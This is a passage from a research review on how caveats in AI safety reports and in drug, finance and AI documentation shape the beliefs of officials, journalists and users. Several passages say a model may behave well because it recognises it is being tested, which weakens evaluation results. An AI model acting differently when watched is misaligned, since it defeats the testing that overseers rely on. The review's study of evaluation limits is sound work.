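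The European Food Safety Authority has faced the same problem with the word "safe". *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that the word implies an acceptable level of certainty, and that assessors can use it without qualification once somebody has defined that level. "Low" could work the same way if a developer stated, for instance, that it meant a chance below 1% over the next year. The climate panel's scale would be too coarse for this purpose because its lowest category covers everything below 1%. A one-in-200 chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance would both fall in that category, though they call for very different responses.

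"Cannot rule out" is worse, because it is true of almost any risk. When a company uses it about biological weapons, some readers will take it as an admission that the danger is real and others as legal caution. The phrase doesn't give a probability or indicate how hard the testers looked.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes replace it. If a model misbehaves in a share *q* of cases, the chance that *n* independent trials turn up nothing is

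$$(1-q)^n$$

If the true rate is 1%, the chance of finding no cases in 300 trials is about 5%. So if 300 trials turn up nothing, a rate above 1% is hard to believe, at least in conditions like those of the test. After 30 trials with no cases, the rate could still be nearly 10%. A developer could print that upper limit next to the words "we found no cases".

This calculation covers only direct uncertainty. If the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, 300 clean trials are weak evidence of what it will do in use, and the 1% figure could make readers too confident. The evaluators would also need to estimate the chance that the tests missed the behaviour altogether, for example one in five. That estimate would be a judgement, as the word "low" would be, but a number is easier for other experts to dispute. The ranges in the experiments by van der Bles and Kerr came from statistics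 and models, so it is still unclear whether readers would mistake an evaluator's judgement for a measurement.

### Which caveats moved people in the right direction

Much of this research measured trust, which can't show by itself whether a caveat helped, because whether lower trust is an improvement or a mistake depends on how strong the evidence is.

| Research | What people read | What the researchers measured |
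|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues; Kerr and colleagues | Statistics with a range or a vague statement | Perceived uncertainty and trust |
| Gustafson and Rice (review) | Science messages with various kinds of doubt | Belief, credibility and intentions |
| Schwartz and Woloshin's 2011 trial | Facts about two drugs, with or without their implications | Choice, with one option better supported |
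| Drug facts box trial | Advertisements with or without a table of results | Choice, with one option better |
| Cherla | Five caveats about a cancer drug | Choice with no right answer, and confidence |
| Budescu and colleagues | Climate panel phrases, with or without numbers beside them | Match between readers' numbers and the intended ones |

Budescu's experiment comes closest to measuring calibration, but it tested whether readers understood the panel, not whether the panel was right. The two trials by Schwartz and Woloshin in which one drug was the better choice are the strongest evidence that a caveat can improve decisions. In the 2011 trial, the improvement came from a sentence explaining why the limitation mattered.

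The case for stating the direction of an error rests more on reasoning than on experiments, because none of these studies compared a caveat that gave the direction with one that didn't. Still, Belviq's label shows how much a reader misses when a caveat leaves out the direction.

The size of the error is harder to communicate. People largely ignored it when they had nothing to compare it with, so evaluators may need to give a comparison alongside the figure. For example, they could write, "This test would catch about half of the models that have the ability, and our usual test would catch nine in ten." The second figure gives readers some sense of whether half is good or bad.

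An evaluator with ten days and five tasks might write, "We would probably have missed abilities that take weeks to bring out, so the model may be more capable than our results suggest." That sentence states the consequence of the test's limits and the direction of the possible error, and it is short enough for an executive summary. If the evaluator has kept a record of what its earlier short tests missed, it could also estimate the size of the error.

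## Studies of how policymakers and the press treat caveated evidence

Most participants in the experiments on caveats were members of the public making decisions for themselves. Officials might handle uncertainty better, because they decide on behalf of others and many of them read evaluations as part of their job. The research on officials mostly concerns foreign aid, education and federal spending, but some of it measures how much their beliefs change when the evidence is weak.

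### How officials update their beliefs

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies and mid-level ministry staff. The others were researchers or staff of the two banks and aid agencies. Senior officials often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like these.

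Participants estimated how much a school meals programme or cash payments to families would raise school enrolment from 90%. They used sliders to spread probabilities over the possible effects, which showed both what they expected and how sure they were. They then saw two invented study results and moved the sliders again. Some saw only the estimates, while others also saw confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, which extended 2 or 3 percentage points either side of the estimate.

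The results were either slightly better or slightly worse than the participant had expected. Someone who expected a rise of 2 points saw studies reporting 1 and 4, or studies reporting 0 and 3. The averages, 2.5 and 1.5, are equally far from 2, so a consistent reader would change their estimate by the same amount in either case. Participants changed theirs more when the results were better than expected. The odds that they gave the new results more weight than their earlier belief were also about twice as high in that case.

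Vivalt and Coville also compared each participant with an ideal reader who had the same starting beliefs and applied Bayes' rule. Participants seemed to distinguish too little between narrow and wide intervals, but this was statistically significant in only one of three analyses. The answers were noisy, and nearly half implied that a participant's beliefs had moved away from the new results or past them. This tendency to neglect interval width was clearer in a larger group of online workers who did the same task.

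Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant reading six new studies to see how the two errors add up. This reader would expect a rise of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for the ideal reader, and would be 95% sure that the rise was within a range 2.2 points wide, when the range should have been 3.2 points wide. Vivalt and Coville warn against relying too heavily on these figures, but the excess confidence still looks like a bigger problem than the optimism.

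The policymakers knew less about the programmes than the researchers did, but began with higher and more confident expectations. The two groups' errors didn't differ significantly, so research training may offer little protection against them.

Good news is harder to define in an AI safety report. An official who hopes to attract an AI company might respond more to a reassuring test result, while an official who has sponsored a safety bill might respond more to an alarming one.

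### When a reader neglects the interval

Suppose an official thinks a new AI model raises novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by about 10 percentage points, and is 95% sure the true figure is between 0 and 20. The developer then runs an uplift trial and measures zero uplift, but the trial is small and its confidence interval runs from -20 to 20.

An ideal reader gives more weight to whichever source is more precise. The official's belief has a standard deviation of about 5 points and the trial result one of about 10, so the weight on the trial should be

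$$k = \frac{5^2}{5^2 + 10^2} = 0.2$$

The official's estimate should therefore fall only from 10 to 8, with a 95% range of roughly -1 to 17.

Now suppose the official hardly looks at the interval and treats the result as if it ran from -5 to 5. The weight on the trial rises to 0.8, the estimate falls to 2, and the range shrinks to about -2.5 to 6.5. Say the official would demand extra safeguards for an uplift above 5 points. Before the trial, the chance that the model exceeded that limit was 84%. The trial should lower it only slightly, to 75%, but the official puts it at 9%. This mistake is worse than the typical one in Vivalt and Coville's simulation, but it works in the same way.

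In a more encouraging part of their survey, they asked 308 participants to divide a small amount of real money between cash payments, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one participant's choice. Participants who saw results for cash payments with intervals of ±5 points instead of ±2 gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to cash payments and 5.7 points more to further research. As in Cherla's experiment on cancer drugs, uncertainty affected choices more clearly than beliefs.

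Participants who saw wide intervals responded about as strongly to a higher estimate as those who saw narrow ones. They seem to have subtracted a fixed amount for uncertainty without treating the estimate as less informative, although the survey was too small to be sure. The option of funding more research may also have helped by giving them a way to act on the uncertainty. A regulator who can only approve or block a model has no such option, which is an argument for letting regulators order further tests.

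People may also understand sample sizes better than confidence intervals. In a follow-up with 877 online workers, Vivalt and Coville asked how many tokens participants would pay for study results of varying precision. An ideal reader would have paid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise. When the workers saw 95% confidence intervals, they offered about 22 and 17. When they saw the equivalent sample sizes, they offered 26 and 15, which is better but still far from ideal. They offered more for a result with a 99% interval than for the same result with a 95% interval, which suggests they didn't understand what the percentages meant.

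### Helping officials judge how much a result matters

Officials can have trouble even with figures that have no margin of error. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, showed descriptions of invented programmes to 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies, many of them senior. Each description stated how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it achieved its final goal or only a step towards it. The officials then chose the highest cost at which they would fund each one.

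Toma and Bell found that officials valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as highly. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since officials may have reasons to want a programme that don't depend on the size of its impact. But two changes made them more sensitive to impact. When officials saw two versions of a programme side by side, a tenfold difference in impact raised their valuation almost fourfold. When they saw the annual cost per person helped, the same difference raised it more than threefold. They could have worked out that cost from the programme's description, so the difficulty of the arithmetic probably explains part of their initial insensitivity.

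The result for programmes that achieved only a step towards their goal is especially relevant to caveats. A description might state that a programme gets people to click on an advertisement for a health group, and that only 1 in 100 of those who click because of it go on to join. The officials had the number they needed to adjust for this, but Toma and Bell estimate that a hundredfold difference of this kind changed the valuation only about threefold.

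Many AI evaluations also measure a step towards harm, such as answering written questions about biology. A developer might caution that few people who can answer such questions could do the laboratory work. An official who adjusts too little for that caveat will overestimate the danger, so neglecting a caveat doesn't always make a model look safer.

Side-by-side presentation fits the earlier suggestion that evaluators compare a short test with their usual one. But the officials in Toma and Bell's study were comparing programmes, not the quality of tests. Only 13% of the people invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in evidence.

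### What officials look for in a study

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) found that Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials were personally willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations, and changed their beliefs after learning them. But officials and researchers may disagree about what makes a study good.

Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, asked US state and local education officials to choose between pairs of studies on charter schools. The officials preferred studies with more students and more sites, and studies of districts like their own. They had no preference between experiments, which assigned school places by lottery, and observational studies, which are more open to bias. Under federal guidelines, education officials should treat experiments as the strongest evidence.

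Officials' preference for large studies could mislead them when they read a safety report. Anthropic's behavioural audit covers roughly 2,000 scenarios, but even ten times as many wouldn't correct for evaluation awareness. Reporting the sample size may help officials judge random error but distract them from this larger source of doubt. Their preference for studies of places similar to their own is easier to defend. A health ministry, for instance, has good reason to ask whether a test resembled the way its hospitals would use the model.

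Nakajima then asked officials to predict how charter schools would affect maths scores in a described city, and showed some of the officials estimates made by researchers. These officials made large and lasting changes to their predictions only if they also read a short, accessible explanation of how the researchers had reached the estimate. Six weeks later, the average official gave nearly 20% of the weight to the research and the rest to their own earlier belief.

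This seems to conflict with Vivalt and Coville's finding that people become too sure after reading a few studies, but charter schools are a contested issue, and six weeks is long enough to forget a number. Officials with settled views on AI may likewise change their minds very little, whatever the caveats. Nakajima's result is a good reason to explain how a test worked, but it doesn't show whether officials would give a test less weight after reading that its method was weak.

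### Legislators and evidence about AI

The largest experiment on legislators and AI measured what held their attention and did not test how they respond to uncertainty. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. The emails contained a story, expert information or background on the organisation, and the researchers recorded whether recipients clicked the links. Stories engaged the offices as much as expert information did. The researchers' LSE article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), reports that messages about ethical harm were as engaging as messages about economic competition, regardless of party.

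The result suggests that a vivid account of one incident, such as a model breaking into a real company's systems, could attract as much attention as a careful table of test results. But a click doesn't show that anyone believed the message or finished reading it.

Legislators also rely on other people to interpret evidence. *How new issues become polarized* (2026) combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Compromise was common at first, partly because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. When legislators defer to an expert, the expert's summary of a safety report may matter more than the report's own caveats.

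No published trial seems to have compared officials who read an AI safety report with its caveats to officials who read it without them. The evidence is therefore indirect. The closest studies tested responses to numerical uncertainty about aid programmes, not to doubts about whether a test measures the right thing.

### From press release to news story

Most citizens and many officials hear about safety reports from the news, so a caveat reaches them only if both the press office and the journalist keep it. The best evidence comes from health research, which universities and journals announce in press releases. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 996 releases and 1,250 news stories. Only about one in seven releases that made a causal claim from correlational research included a caveat about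 it. The odds that a news story had a caveat were nearly ten times as high when the release included one.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, followed this up with a randomised trial. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases shortly before publication. For some releases, the researchers suggested matching the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence, such as writing that wine "may" increase cancer risk when the study had only observed people. For others, they suggested an explicit statement about causation, such as a caveat that an observational study can't show that wine causes cancer. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got only a trivial change of wording.

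In the trial, researchers suggested adding a statement about causation to some press releases. Of the news stories based on those releases, 15% included such a statement, compared with 10% of the other stories, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was a weak test because press offices could refuse the suggestions and many had already started to write more cautiously. About 40% of the releases in the first group included such a statement, compared with 17% of the rest.

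Adams and colleagues therefore also compared the stories according to what the releases actually said. The table gives their results for observational studies.

| Type of caution | Stories with it when the release had it | Stories with it when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious headline | 56% | 23% |
| Cautious main claim | 64% | 34% |
| Explicit caveat | 20% | 1% |

These comparisons are no longer randomized, so press offices that add caveats may differ in other ways from those that don't. But journalists work from the releases and almost never added this kind of caveat themselves, so the releases probably caused much of the difference.

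Even when a press release contained an explicit caveat, four out of five news stories left it out. Caution in the headline or main claim reached readers much more often, perhaps because a journalist would have to rewrite the claim to remove it. This suggests that a safety report should state a finding and its limit in the same sentence. The caveat is harder to drop from "In ten days of testing, we found no sign that the model could do this" than from a flat statement with the ten days mentioned a page later. The word "may" is also easy to carry over, but it is vague.

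### Whether caveats cost coverage or interest

The trial by Adams and colleagues found no clear sign that caveats reduce news coverage, though press officers might leave them out for fear that they do. Of the releases for which the researchers had suggested a statement about causation, 53% got coverage, compared with 56% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Releases that actually contained such a statement got more coverage than those that didn't, 66% against 52%, although stronger studies or better press offices might explain that. The developer of a leading AI model has even less reason to fear that caveats will reduce coverage, since journalists will cover the launch anyway.

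Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, tested how caveats affect readers. Participants read short science stories, and some rated how confident the researchers seemed, on a scale from 0 to 100. A general caveat that the findings needed more research lowered the rating by about 14 points, and adding a specific reason lowered it by about 19. Other participants rated how interesting the stories were, and the caveats made no detectable difference. In another experiment, which used longer stories, the topic changed interest by 10 points and a caveat changed it by less than 1.

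Bott and colleagues also tested caveats that made no sense. One story reported that testosterone reduces empathy, and its "caveat" was that testosterone also increased activity in a brain area whose function is debated. That doesn't limit the finding, but such caveats still lowered readers' ratings of the scientists' confidence by about 6 points. Readers seem to respond partly to the word "caveat" or "limitation" itself. Bott and colleagues conclude that a caveat is worth including even if most readers won't understand it. The result is also concerning, because a developer could appear suitably cautious by listing limitations that hardly matter.

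Participants rated how confident the researchers were, not how much they themselves believed the finding, so the experiments don't show that the caveats improved anyone's calibration. Participants also had to click through every part of a story, including the caveat at the end, which many newspaper readers would never reach.

In the last experiment, 29 postgraduate journalism students worked in a mock newsroom and decided which press releases deserved a story. Caveats had no detectable effect on their choices. Only 17 of the 323 reasons they gave for decisions about releases with caveats had to do with the caveat. They mentioned novelty, general appeal and audience size far more often. The group was small, and working editors may be less tolerant of caveats than students.

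Caveats may be a greater disadvantage on social media, where users share posts about scientific findings less often when the posts express more uncertainty. Fiscutean and Rosu found that general-interest and science publications both expressed more scientific uncertainty at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but only the science publications still did by its declared end. A legislator who follows AI through a general newspaper may therefore see fewer signs of doubt than a specialist who reads about the same results in a science publication.

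## Experiments on telling people about an AI system's limitations

People who use an AI product often see its warnings directly, not through a press office or journalist. Researchers have tested such warnings in several experiments, which are more relevant to AI safety reports than studies of drugs or unemployment figures are. But most of these warnings concern the AI's errors, while caveats in system cards more often concern what the testers may have missed.

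### A skin cancer detector with a known weakness

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) measured calibration directly, which few of the studies outside AI have done. XAI stands for explainable AI, meaning systems that show users something of how they reached an answer. The researchers recruited 418 people in the UK and registered their hypotheses in advance.

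Each participant judged 15 predictions by an AI that examines photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. They saw each photograph with the AI's melanoma score, a separate score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it most. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The two trust ratings were almost identical, so the researchers combined them. The participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy could earn a £1.50 bonus.

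Before the task, participants received one of five introductions. One had no example predictions. Three had two examples, either both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The fifth had one of each and also disclosed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and the AI's performance. If the AI was right in 12 of the 15 cases, or 80%, a participant whose ratings averaged 70 was 10 points off. The researchers repeated the analysis with six benchmarks, including the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy in the cases the participant had seen.

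Only the introduction that disclosed the weakness reliably affected calibration, and it did so only in the case-by-case ratings. Compared with the introduction without examples, it made a significant difference in three of the six analyses of trust and four of the six analyses of estimated accuracy. On a 30-question scale of general trust in the AI, the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for factors such as how trusting participants had been beforehand.

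Participants who learned of the weakness trusted the predictions more than those who saw no examples (an average of about 73 versus 67), and their accuracy estimates were also about 6 points higher. Whether the extra trust helped depends on whether a participant would otherwise have underrated or overrated the AI. Ventura and colleagues call the differences inconsistent, so the result only weakly supports the idea that disclosing limitations improves calibration.

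The warning may not have caused the rise in trust, because the participants who read it had also seen two examples. A fairer comparison is with participants who saw one confident and one unconfident prediction but no warning, and the study found no significant difference in trust between these two groups. People may have trusted the AI more simply because they knew more about it. If so, the warning did little to raise or lower trust, although a check suggested that participants had taken it in.

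The cases people saw seemed to matter far more than the introductions. The researchers prepared five sets of 15 cases, and the set a participant received explained 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was and 33% for their accuracy estimates. The introductions explained about 3% of each. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people's experience with an AI influences them more than what they read about it beforehand.

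But part of that gap is probably built into the measure. If every participant rated every prediction 70, those whose AI was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, and those whose AI was right 50% of the time would be 20 points off. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had learned anything from the cases. The sets explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introductions explained about 5%.

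Participants also never found out which predictions were right, which may be why their calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases. Policymakers often lack this kind of feedback too. A legislator who has used a chatbot every day for a year knows a good deal about its ordinary answers, but has learned almost nothing about whether it could help someone build a weapon.

### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

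Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment on the AI-written answers in Google's search results. They collected the answers in January 2024 and showed them to 4,927 Americans that March and April, so the results concern an early system and users who had less practice than people do now. Each participant read nine answers, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated their trust in each one on a seven-point scale.

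One group saw answers with coloured highlighting. Orange meant that a search had found conflicting content or nothing relevant, and green meant that it had found similar content. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. On average, highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.18 points. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both colours.

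Li and Aral conclude that both versions lowered trust, but their averages suggest that nearly all of the drop came from the version with only orange. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, an average drop of 0.16 and a gap of 0.34 between the versions imply that orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point and that the two colours together hardly changed it. Readers may not lose trust in a whole document if they can see which parts are well supported, which would be a reason for a system card to mark its strong results as well as its weak ones.

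It isn't clear whether the drop in trust was justified, because participants rated whole answers rather than the highlighted statements. The answer on inflation mistakenly listed measures for fighting deflation, and the one on vaccines misstated an age range. Highlighting lowered trust in both, but also in the answers on tax, healthcare and climate change, where Li and Aral report no such errors. Participants also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer, although a warning should ideally make people look more closely.

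Another group saw answers with links to sources, which raised trust by 0.09 points. In some answers, the researchers replaced a link with one that was broken or led to an irrelevant page, which made no detectable difference. Similarly, a system card may gain credibility from technical detail that few readers will check.

Another group first read a description of the search feature, adapted from Google's own. It had a long paragraph on the advantages, including safeguards against false statements, and a single sentence on the limitations. This part of the experiment is probably the most like a system card, because it used a company's description of its product's weaknesses and protections. The description had no effect on trust on average, but it made participants without a college degree more willing to share the answers.

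### Warnings on chatbots

Many chatbots display a standard line such as "AI can make mistakes" below every conversation. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared this line with fuller warnings in a preregistered experiment on 500 American adults. All participants saw a chatbot answer the same five health questions, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness. The comparison group saw only the standard line. Everyone else first read a set of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply.

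The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, but adding an explanation of how the technology produces such errors made no clear difference (p = .071). Participants who read the cards were also less inclined to choose a chatbot over an ordinary web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

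But the cards didn't make participants more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Their average confidence was 3.85, compared with 3.97 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants seem to have learned that they should worry, but not what to do about it. Readers have the same problem when a caveat comes without any indication of how much it matters.

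The effects also varied with how much people already knew about AI. In the comparison group, participants who understood less about AI trusted chatbots more. The cards lowered these participants' trust the most, narrowing the gap with better-informed participants. That is encouraging if their extra trust came from not knowing the risks. Participants who knew more about AI reported more confidence in their decisions with the cards than without them. If the same is true of safety reports, a caveat would mainly make lay readers warier and would give experts the most practical guidance.

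Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, so their experiment can't show whether anyone's trust ended up at the right level. Participants who saw the cards were also asked to rate how important each risk was, while the comparison group was not. Some may then have reported lower trust because the researchers seemed to expect it.

The drop in trust still contrasts with the result for the skin cancer detector. One possible reason is that the cards showed a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it, whereas the detector's users read about a technical weakness and had to work out for themselves how much it mattered. This would fit Schwartz and Woloshin's finding that people choose better between drugs when they read why a limitation matters. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure of this explanation.

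Some people may even take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026) makes this claim in *The Transparency Trap*, based on open comments in a survey. One respondent, for example, felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. The idea is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it. It had only 52 respondents, who gave 378 ratings of short texts on finance, medicine and AI. Moving the disclaimer or printing it in bold had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. Respondents also rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, so the question can't have measured influence very well.

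An outside endorsement may be more likely to make people trust an AI system too much. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which certification raised people's trust in an AI before they had used it and made them less vigilant. Naming outside testers in a system card could have the same effect.

### Short cards and long reports

Trials of AI documentation are relevant to safety reports even when they don't involve dangerous abilities. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 235 Americans read about two invented systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Each person read a one-page card about one system and a full report about the other. Both formats covered the system's data, accuracy, benefits, risks and safeguards, but the report described them at greater length.

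After reading each document, participants wrote an email for or against using the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which format the writer had used.

| Group | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers (65) | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts (65) | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
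| Members of the public (105) | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The compliance experts are probably the participants most like officials, since they worked in legal roles and often used AI. They gained about as much from the card as the developers did, which suggests that professional readers need clear summaries too. Because the two formats had largely the same content, the trial is better evidence about layout than most of the drug fact box studies.

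But emails were scored on whether they made a clear recommendation and supported it with varied arguments about risks, benefits, data and safeguards, not on calibration. A well-organised email that badly misjudged the danger could therefore score 5. The card also covers exactly those topics, so it may have worked partly as a template for the email. The scorers belonged to the team that had designed the card, which could have biased them, although hiding the format from them reduces that risk.

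Some participants thought the one-page card was too simple for a complex decision, and one developer suspected that something was missing. That reaction is sensible, but it may lead people to trust shorter documents less. Bogucka and colleagues describe a study by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one, but considered the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading the short one. Readers may take length as a sign of thoroughness, in which case a developer could gain trust by publishing a document that most people can't follow.

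Earlier research focused on whether people could use documentation and whether it attracted them to a model. In a 2022 interview study, Crisan and colleagues examined interactive model cards, which readers can explore as well as read. *MetaGAI* (2026) summarises the study as finding that these cards better support users' understanding of how a model behaves. Interviews are good for finding out what confuses people, but they can't show how much a caveat changes what readers believe.

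Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, tested whether documentation affects use. They worked with Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Only 17.4% of the 32,111 model cards they examined there had a section on limitations. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had had little or no documentation, and the researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

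Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, while those of comparable models without new cards didn't change significantly. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak, because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving.

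The study therefore gives only modest support to the idea that documentation attracts users. It also can't separate the effect of stating limitations from that of everything else on the cards, such as instructions. More downloads could mean that people found a suitable model more easily, or that a professional-looking page made them trust a poor one.

### From one answer to a release decision

As with officials, no published experiment seems to have shown lay readers a system card or the result of a safety evaluation and measured whether its caveats made their beliefs more accurate. Researchers have asked some professional readers what they want. For example, in *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 technical and policy specialists while developing a format with separate views for researchers and other readers. But a reader can like a format and find it useful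 without drawing the right conclusion from it.

A chatbot user and a policymaker also need different things from a warning. The user is judging one answer and can often check it elsewhere, while the policymaker has to judge what a model will do across all its uses, including rare ones. Suppose a chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. Someone who has 500 conversations a year has about a 0.5% chance of getting such advice, and could reasonably ignore the risk. But if the chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, a policymaker should expect about 100 cases daily. A warning that gives the user an accurate sense of their own risk could therefore lead the policymaker to greatly underestimate the total harm.

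A user who learns that an AI makes mistakes should usually trust its answers less, whereas a policymaker who learns that a model may have recognised its tests should become less sure of the test results. The model isn't necessarily more dangerous than those results suggest. An experiment that measures only trust in the AI would miss this difference, because a reader could trust the model less while remaining just as confident in the test.

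Researchers could fill the gap with models that are now a few years old. They could give one group of legislative staff a model's original evaluation with its caveats, give another group the same evaluation without them, and ask both how likely the model was to have a particular dangerous ability. Later, more thorough testing of the same model would show which group's estimates were more accurate.

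## Disclosure rules in medicine, finance and auditing

Legislators who want AI developers to disclose more can look at medicine, finance and auditing, where disclosure is already compulsory. Doctors, listed companies and auditors have had years to adapt to such rules, and some have complied in unintended ways. Unlike one-hour laboratory games, field studies can capture these reactions, but they make it harder to establish cause and effect.

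### Payments to doctors

In the US, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they pay doctors. The government has published the figures on a website called Open Payments since September 2014. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) reports that less than 5% of American adults say they have used the site or know about their own doctor's payments.

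Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, tested the effect of telling patients directly about their doctors' industry ties. The 1,903 patients, all from a large academic hospital, had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. Some received a reminder letter that disclosed these ties, while others got a letter without the disclosure. The disclosure made no difference to how many patients cancelled or missed their appointments. Among the 867 who attended and answered a survey, it improved knowledge of the doctor's ties but didn't significantly change trust in the doctor or the hospital.

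Some of the letters also explained the risks or benefits of such ties, and this made no difference either. Short explanations did help people choose between drugs in Schwartz and Woloshin's trial, but those people had a second drug to choose, whereas these patients would have had to find another doctor, who might have similar ties. The trial of the letters would also have missed patients who kept their appointments but then questioned a prescription.

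Publicity may have had more effect than the letters. Kanter and colleagues surveyed the same people around the first release of payment data and again two years later. They compared Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, which already had disclosure laws, with states where the information was new. In those states, people's trust in their own doctor fell by 0.56 points relative to the other three, on a scale from 5 to 25 with a starting average of 20.5. Trust fell whether or not people knew their doctor had taken money.

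The comparison group was only 144 people, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But if the result is right, some doctors who had taken no payments also lost their patients' trust. Kanter and colleagues suggest that news coverage of very large payments to a minority of doctors may have alarmed patients. Coverage of one AI developer's frank report could similarly lower trust in every developer, including those with better tests.

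The Sunshine Act may have affected doctors and companies more than patients. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* found that the law reduced the meals companies bought for doctors. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* linked the law to more payments, mostly food and drink, but a lower median value. Deck and Tracy summarise earlier studies that also found mixed effects. One found that the federal law hardly changed the average payment but led to larger payments to fewer doctors. Another found that in states that posted payments publicly, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

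Doctors may have given up ties that were worth little to them and kept the lucrative ones. This would fit Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, in which disclosure led some advisors to refuse a conflict of interest but didn't improve the advice of those who accepted it. A public register of ties between AI developers and outside evaluators might likewise end small favours but leave large contracts in place.

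The benefit to patients is less clear. Deck and Tracy also describe a study that found a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for both generic and branded versions, so doctors weren't simply switching to cheaper equivalents, and some patients may have gone without a drug they needed.

### Analysts' recommendations

Stock analysts tend to rate companies too favourably, especially when they are affiliated with the bank that sells a company's shares to the public. *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) used New York Stock Exchange data to test whether investors allowed for this bias, comparing large traders (mostly institutions) with small traders (mostly individuals).

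| Analyst's recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | No unusual trading | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No unusual trading |

Small traders took analysts' recommendations literally, while large traders read each one a grade lower, treating "hold" as "sell". Large traders also discounted positive recommendations more when they came from affiliated analysts, a distinction that small traders didn't make. Small traders' credulity made their investments do worse than they should have.

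This study looked at ordinary trading, so it can't show that disclosure caused the difference. Large traders may have known about analysts' incentives from experience, without reading any notice. They also had a long record of recommendations to compare with later share prices, which a declared conflict of interest doesn't provide. Such a record shows roughly how far to discount the advice.

Readers may need to translate the words in a safety report in a similar way. A developer is unlikely to release a model and call its risk "high", so "low" could be one of the worst ratings it uses in practice. An outsider who takes "low" literally would be reassured by a rating that might worry an experienced reader, particularly if the previous rating was "very low". Unlike investors, readers of safety reports have no share price to help them see which past ratings were wrong.

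### A law that rewards caveats

Companies also publish forecasts, and investors sometimes sue when one turns out to be wrong. In 1995, the US Congress created a legal protection called a safe harbor because it worried that the threat of lawsuits was discouraging companies from sharing useful expectations. Under the U.S. Code, a listed company isn't liable in a private lawsuit for a forward-looking statement if it labels the statement as such and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make actual results differ.

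A company can also escape liability if the investor fails to prove that whoever made or approved the forecast knew it was false. Either protection is enough on its own, so in principle a good enough caveat can protect a forecast whose author didn't believe it. Neither protection covers forecasts made in an initial public offering, for example, and both apply only to private lawsuits.

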